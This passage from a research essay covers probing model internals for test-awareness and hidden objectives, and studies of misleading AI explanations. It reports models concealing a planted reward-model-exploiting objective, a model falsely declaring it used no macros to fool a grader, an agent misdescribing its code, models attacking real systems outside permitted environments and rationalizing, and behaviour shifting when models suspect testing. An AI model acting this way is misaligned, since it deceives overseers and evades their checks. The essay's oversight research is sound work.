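A safety test is of little use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's simulations, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and finds information it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

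Nobody can look up whether the model really suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion, and checked whether the NLA's readings moved in the expected direction. They scored each transcript as follows:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls.
2. Have the NLA describe the activation at each one.
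3. Have a language model judge whether each description refers to a test.
4. Count the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions does.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 97%.

| Change | Expected effect on readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with ordinary use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
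| Steering towards or away from the idea of being tested | Up or down | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Down | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences small enough to be noise |

The 5% threshold comes from a control set of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The method flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this rate as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation means little by itself. In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared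 with less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

On the blackmail test, the only one where the model openly voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's text did. Sampling is part of the reason. If a response has 5,000 tokens and the model voices its suspicion in 50 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage about 60% of the time. But sampling can't explain why the descriptions of tokens right next to the open statement didn't mention a test either. Torrielli and colleagues, who looked for better ways to choose tokens, also warn that selective inspection could miss threats, and they ask users to corroborate explanations independently.

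Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. They considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but the model could work out the answer afresh from the whole transcript, or answer dishonestly.

Even the comparisons have weaknesses. The judge counted phrases such as "GPQA-style question" as awareness of being tested (GPQA is a set of hard science questions), but a model can recognise the format of an exam question without concluding that it is being tested. Rewriting the question in an everyday style removes the format, so the count could fall even if the model had never suspected a test. The steering test doesn't show that the model would normally be in the state the added vector represents, because a working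 verbalizer should report the vector either way. Still, all three changes moved the readings in the expected direction, so the NLA is very likely detecting something connected with tests.

### A model with a planted objective

Šekrst and Geld point out that auditors lack ground truth for the behaviours these tools are meant to catch. Researchers know a model's hidden objective for certain only when they have planted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a model's outputs during training.

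Researchers first trained the altered Haiku on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated. It could always talk to the target, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. An investigation succeeded only if the agent's report went beyond listing the target's odd habits and established that the target knew these habits exploited known flaws in reward models.

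Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the reply referred to known reward-model biases. If each run had a 13% chance of success, ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one success, but the auditor would still have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones.

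NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, because these agents often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. NLAs mainly helped the agents connect an odd habit to the objective behind it, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents discovered. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition.

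The researchers' choice of layer probably favoured the NLA. They placed it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. They also trained NLAs at a layer two thirds of the way through the network, the depth they used for their other NLAs. Their explanations often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Someone looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose.

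The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it too had learned about the Oxford study. When it named the study, it may have been drawing partly on its own weights rather than the activation. This makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations held. An auditor might not mind, since she could copy any suspect model in the same way, and the copy would include whatever the original had learned.

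### Readings in system cards

Companies have since used NLAs on newer models. Bazzani and Mossing describe an investigation during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which NLAs showed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. In a separate investigation, NLAs described an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as trying to avoid detection after an unauthorised action.

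System cards, the reports released with a model, now also include measurements of the model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. In its mid-2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 went further. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the model's internal states for each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings connected the suspicion to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the outside critic cheema (2026)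 objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour.

The objection seems right. A score of 6 is a causal claim, but the judge infers it from readings and a transcript. In CHIVE, NLAs also didn't help predict the effects of prompt edits.

Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one very artificial task, and it measured the effect of telling the model about a test, not of the model suspecting one. But it shows both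 the direction and the size of an effect, and it was done outside the company.

### False accounts of an agent's own work

The same outside tests also revealed that an agent had misdescribed what it had done. A grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's account of them was so convincing that the grader at first appeared to be wrong. peralice eventually compared the account with the code and found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in the code. The difference materially changed what the solution did. This comparison didn't require access to the model's activations.

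In a case from the Mythos Preview audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had NLA descriptions of the model's internal state. The model's instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it had used none. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The script shows that the declaration is false, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA.

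### An explanation that the developer withdrew

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It concluded that the models did so because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, which is what they had written in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

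Much of the new evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5. The investigators showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently in context.

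They also restarted the model from points in the transcript, with the evidence edited. From one of these points, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of reasoning texts acknowledging that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share of runs in which the model went beyond its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made the model abandon its original plan in every run, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to continue. The model's stated reason, that the systems were simulated, implies that it would have acted differently given evidence that they were real. This was false over a wide range of evidence, although it was true when the evidence was unambiguous.

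The model's answers to follow-up questions were also inconsistent. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note. When it conceded some chance of harm and the investigators then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time.

NLA readings added less. Of 234 actions for which the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions suggesting it was real. To interpret this figure, we would need to know how often the NLA gives the same reading when the environment really is simulated. One of the published examples refers to a "real" web page that had just loaded, which might only mean that the page worked.

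The investigators also applied NLAs to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic offers a harmless interpretation: the model may have been writing an argument for continuing, and the NLA may have just described that text. It considers the internal readings inconclusive on their own.

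The investigators tried a control for another model involved in the incidents. They found stable signs of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but continued its task, and in none where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if the second group was only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, the contrast is weak, because at the same rate of about 5%, a group of 15 would contain no such signs almost half the time.

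The main evidence for the revised account therefore comes from the edited transcripts and repeated questions. Anthropic designed and ran these tests on its own models and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

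## How inaccurate explanations affect operators

Suppose an operator watches the *Frogger* agent, reads a caption with each move, and can stop the frog when she expects a mistake. The captions can change how confident she is that the frog will cross safely, how well she actually predicts its moves and catches its mistakes, and how well she and others, such as her manager, believe she can do this. A manager who thinks she understands the frog may let it play on a busier road. If the captions raise everyone's confidence but don't change her ability, the frog gets less supervision than anyone realises.

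Her reliance on the frog is well placed if she lets good moves go ahead and stops bad ones. A simple measure is

well-placed reliance = share of good moves accepted − share of bad moves accepted

Suppose 80 of 100 moves are good, and an operator accepts 76 of these and 18 of the 20 bad ones. Her score is the percentage of good moves she accepted minus the percentage of bad moves she accepted, or 95% − 90% = 5 points. She made the right decision 78 times, while someone who accepted every move without looking would have been right 80 times and scored 0.

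### Reasons from language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) collected the data required for this measure in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates questions from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Most participants could not solve the questions themselves.

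One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written by a different model (DeepSeek V3), or V3's arguments both for and against the answer. The last column gives the share of responses in which participants rated the text helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Rated helpful |
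|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| V3's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| V3's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw R1's reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones, so they were better at judging when to rely on the model. V3's one-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, while its two-sided arguments lowered it by about 7. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

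More worryingly, participants rated V3's one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although the answer came from R1. They rated R1's own reasoning the least helpful. Nobody measured how faithful either text was, and R1's reasoning may also misdescribe its computation. But V3 was only justifying R1's answer, so its argument could make people feel they understood R1 without using any information from R1's computation.

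Finding R1's reasoning helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they called it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). They rated the reasoning after judging the answers, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

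V3's two-sided arguments were about whether the answer was right, so they could help people catch errors without describing R1. Similarly, a caption that warns of a truck may help the operator stop the frog in time, even if the truck did not affect the frog's move.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) gives another example of a useful explanation. Participants solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, meaning people followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. The explanation highlighted a path through the maze, which probably made the AI's answer easier to check. A sentence about the AI's reasons usually doesn't help people check the answer in this way.

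Explanations may matter less when people can see whether a plan works. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that people's trust rose with the correctness of the plans, and that explanations did not increase trust when the plans were equally correct. The paper suggests that explanations may have helped people reach a more appropriate level of trust by revealing the planner's limitations.

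### The question from 2017

These experiments compared kinds of explanation, but none gradually reduced an explanation's accuracy to see when people would lose confidence. Ehsan and colleagues had proposed such a test in 2017, after a study of three robots that acted identically but spoke differently.

The researchers asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. The robots moved through a disguised version of *Frogger*, and each participant watched six videos, three of successes and three of failures. One robot gave rationales from the explainer trained on players' remarks. A second only announced its move, such as "I will move right", and the third displayed the numerical values it had calculated.

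Participants ranked the robots by how satisfied they were with what each one said, placing the robot that gave rationales first and the one that displayed numbers last. The robots behaved the same way, so the difference must have come from how they communicated. But satisfaction is not the same as confidence, and nobody tested whether the rationales helped participants predict anything. One participant felt able to get into the robot's mind. This confidence was misplaced, because the explainer had received no information from inside the agent.

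Ehsan and colleagues then asked how inaccurate rationalizations could become before people's confidence and rapport suffered. They suggested repeating the experiment with more and more errors in the rationalizations.

Ehsan and colleagues' 2019 studies measured confidence directly but did not answer this question. In the first, 128 people watched five *Frogger* moves, each with three rationales: one from the new explainer, the best one a player had given for that move, and a random remark by a player. The explainer's rationales inspired more confidence than the random remarks but less than the best human ones. The order was the same for how human the rationales seemed, how well they justified the move and how much they helped people understand it.

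In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the explainer. The version that received the whole board made 48 of them more confident in the agent, compared with 15 for the version that received only the squares around the frog. People also preferred the whole-board version for explaining a mistake (46 to 17) and unexpected behaviour (45 to 18). They liked its detail and apparent planning.

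However, human players made all the moves in these videos, so there was no agent's computation for either style of explanation to describe. The 48 to 15 result shows that people have more confidence in an agent that sounds as if it plans ahead. One participant expected that knowing the agent's plans would help catch mistakes before they happened. The study did not test this, and believing the agent has a plan it doesn't have could make its mistakes harder to anticipate.

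### Errors that people can see

How much inaccuracy people tolerate probably depends on whether they can see it. If a caption mentions a truck and there is no truck on the board, the operator can see the error. But if the clock-driven frog steps left on the eighth tick while a car approaches, the caption "I moved left to avoid the car" fits everything on the screen. It is wrong only about why the frog moved, which the operator can't see.

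Visible errors can reduce confidence. One participant in the first 2019 study reported "very low confidence" after reading rationales that mentioned an object that wasn't there. But a larger experiment shows that people often miss errors they could have found.

In that experiment, Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step or detail, added a contradiction, or invented something not in the picture or description. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

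| Reasoning | Participants who flagged an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants missed most of the omissions. Some of those who flagged one were probably guessing, since 15.5% of participants flagged an error in reasoning that was sound. The researchers had asked them directly about errors, so an operator at work might notice even fewer omissions.

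Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 for those who flagged an error and 3.12 for those who missed it. The second figure was almost as high as for sound reasoning. The researchers could not control who noticed an error, so part of this difference may be due to distrustful people looking harder. Confident wording also made errors harder to find. Participants flagged an error in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 50.4% of hedged ones, but trust was nearly the same for both.

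Omissions, which people are poor at spotting, were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models. In the hint tests, chains of thought often left out the hint that had changed the answer. Such an omission should be even harder to notice, because the reader may not know that the hint had any effect, whereas Park's participants could compare the reasoning with the picture.

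*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) had earlier varied an AI's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations separately. Participants decided whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. For one group, the explanation highlighted the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the classifier. For another, it highlighted four random words. A third group saw no highlighting.

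The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. Trust in the classifier that was nearly always wrong stayed low whatever the explanation. For the classifier with middling accuracy, average trust was 2.6 with faithful highlighting or none, but 2.2 with random highlighting. For the most accurate classifier, it was 2.7 with either kind of highlighting and 3.0 with none.

Participants' behavior differed from what they reported. The researchers counted how often people changed a correct label to match a mistake by the most accurate classifier. They did so in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none. Faithful explanations may have made people more likely to follow a mistake even as they reported less trust. However, each person saw only about one such mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous.

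People may not notice that an explanation is made of random words unless they read it closely. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people complied more often with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. The content of the reason mattered when complying had greater consequences. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues studied how such empty explanations affect trust in intelligent systems.

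Incorrect explanations can also make people's own work worse. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations from an AI made people worse at identifying birds. Non-experts were affected most, perhaps because experts could see the errors. In a similar experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on architectural styles, incorrect written explanations also made people worse at the task when they later did it alone.

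### Errors hidden in the agent

Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept an explanation that looks meaningful but doesn't match the model. Baer and colleagues have since run the cleanest test of this, although they used coloured bands as explanations instead of sentences.

In one experiment, 200 people saw jagged line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, but random bumps elsewhere looked much the same. A coloured band marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. The band covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch, depending on the participant's group, and any remaining part of the band fell to one side. It looked equally convincing in every group, and the AI followed the same rule throughout. Participants practised predicting the AI's decisions on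 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted them on 20 more without feedback.

| Band on the correct stretch | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

The group with 85% coverage predicted 62.5% correctly, which was too close to the top group's result for a firm conclusion. Between the top and bottom groups, the advantage over guessing fell by almost nine tenths, from 19 points to 2.5, while the share of people who felt they understood the AI fell by only a little over a third. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their actual accuracy only when the band was fully correct, and even then not strongly (0.28 to 0.43). So an operator couldn't rely on her own sense of understanding to detect a faulty explanation.

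Some people also predicted the decisions well without understanding them. In the group with fully correct bands, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, but 11 of them described the wrong rule or none at all.

The study did not measure confidence in the AI. It also had no group without bands, so we can't tell whether a misplaced band was worse than no band. A written reason might mislead people more than a coloured band, because it can sound convincing by itself.

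In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters and assess headlines suggested by language models. Some headlines came with written justifications that the model had been prompted to make false. Participants trusted these responses about as much as the others when they rated each one on its own, but ranked them lower when they compared responses side by side.

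Operators usually see one explanation at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to their situation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden errors, because a deliberately false justification may also contain visible mistakes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary justifications may not have reflected the model's reasoning either.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,192 participants. They rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then received an AI's verdict and could change their rating. A false verdict without a reason raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict without a reason lowered belief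 by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive reason lowered it by another 0.72.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were no better protected against deceptive reasons, and believed false headlines slightly more when given them. People were less convinced when the reason didn't logically support the verdict, a flaw they could notice without outside knowledge.

These results show that false reasons add to the effect of a false verdict. They don't show what happens when an agent acts well but misdescribes why, because the AI's verdict was also false and its reasons were about the news, not how it had reached that verdict. The trivia part of the study needs extra caution because, in one published example, the study marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct reply, that it is bright orange, as deceptive.

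Lakkaraju and Bastani also studied in 2020 how misleading explanations of a model can manipulate people's trust in it. But none of the experiments described here kept the agent's behaviour the same while giving people a plausible written reason known to be wrong about the agent. Palod and colleagues came close with V3's arguments, but these also differed from R1's reasoning in length and style.

People who work with real agents already encounter this problem. The outside tester did when Claude Fable 5.2 gave a false account of its own solutions.

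### A proposed experiment

An experiment could separate visible errors from hidden ones by using the clock-driven frog and another that actually steps left to avoid cars. When cars arrive on schedule, recordings of the two frogs look identical, and their captions can be identical too. The design proposed below has no results yet.

| Caption | Frog that responds to cars | Frog that follows the clock |
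|---|---|---|
| "I moved left to avoid the car." | No error | Hidden error |
| "I moved left to avoid the car. The truck behind me has stopped." (There is no truck.) | Visible error | Both errors |
| None | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| "I moved left because it was the eighth tick." | Not used | No error, but an odd reason |

The invented truck is visibly wrong but leaves the stated reason for the move unchanged, so researchers can add it without affecting the hidden error. Each participant would go through the same steps:

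1. Watch the recordings with the assigned captions.
2. Estimate how many of the next 20 boards the frog will cross safely. This measures confidence in the agent.
3. Estimate how many of the frog's next 20 moves she will predict correctly. A second person, who has seen the same recordings and captions but not her answers, makes the same estimate about her. These figures measure confidence in her ability.
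4. Predict those 20 moves without captions, so that no caption can give away the move. On half of the boards, cars arrive off schedule.
5. Watch the frog play live and stop it before a bad move. This gives the score for well-placed reliance.
6. Make the estimates again, to show whether she has learned from what happened.

Suppose an operator of the clock-driven frog expects to predict 18 moves correctly. She gets all ten right on the ordinary boards but only two on the others, for a total of 12, six fewer than she expected. If she had been tested only on the ordinary boards, she would have got every move right, and the hidden error would have appeared harmless.

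Before the off-schedule boards, people with the same caption have seen exactly the same thing whichever frog they were watching, so their average confidence can differ only by chance. A hidden error would therefore show up as a gap between confidence and ability. The groups without captions are needed to measure how much of this gap the caption causes, because people may assume that a frog avoids cars without being told.

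To answer the 2017 question, researchers could put the invented truck into 10%, 30% or 60% of the captions and find where confidence falls. They could increase the hidden error in the same way, using frogs that follow the clock in some lanes and respond to cars in others.

The invented truck would probably lower people's confidence without hurting their predictions much, while the hidden error would hurt their predictions without lowering their confidence. Confidence would then be a poor guide to which explanations are useful. The caption about the eighth tick would test this best. If it made people less confident but better at predicting the frog, a developer who chose captions by asking people which they preferred would choose the less useful one.

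With about 50 people in each group, Baer and colleagues expected an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in correct predictions. Seven groups of that size would require about 350 people. Testing whether visible errors help people notice hidden ones would require more. Baer and colleagues propose varying whether the AI is right and whether its explanation is right. Researchers could add this variation by giving some participants frogs that make more mistakes.

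The design could also work with a language-model agent once a counterfactual test has shown what drives its choices, as the swapped nursing applications did for gender. Operators would read captions that cite only the applicants' skills, then predict what the agent would choose if the genders were swapped.
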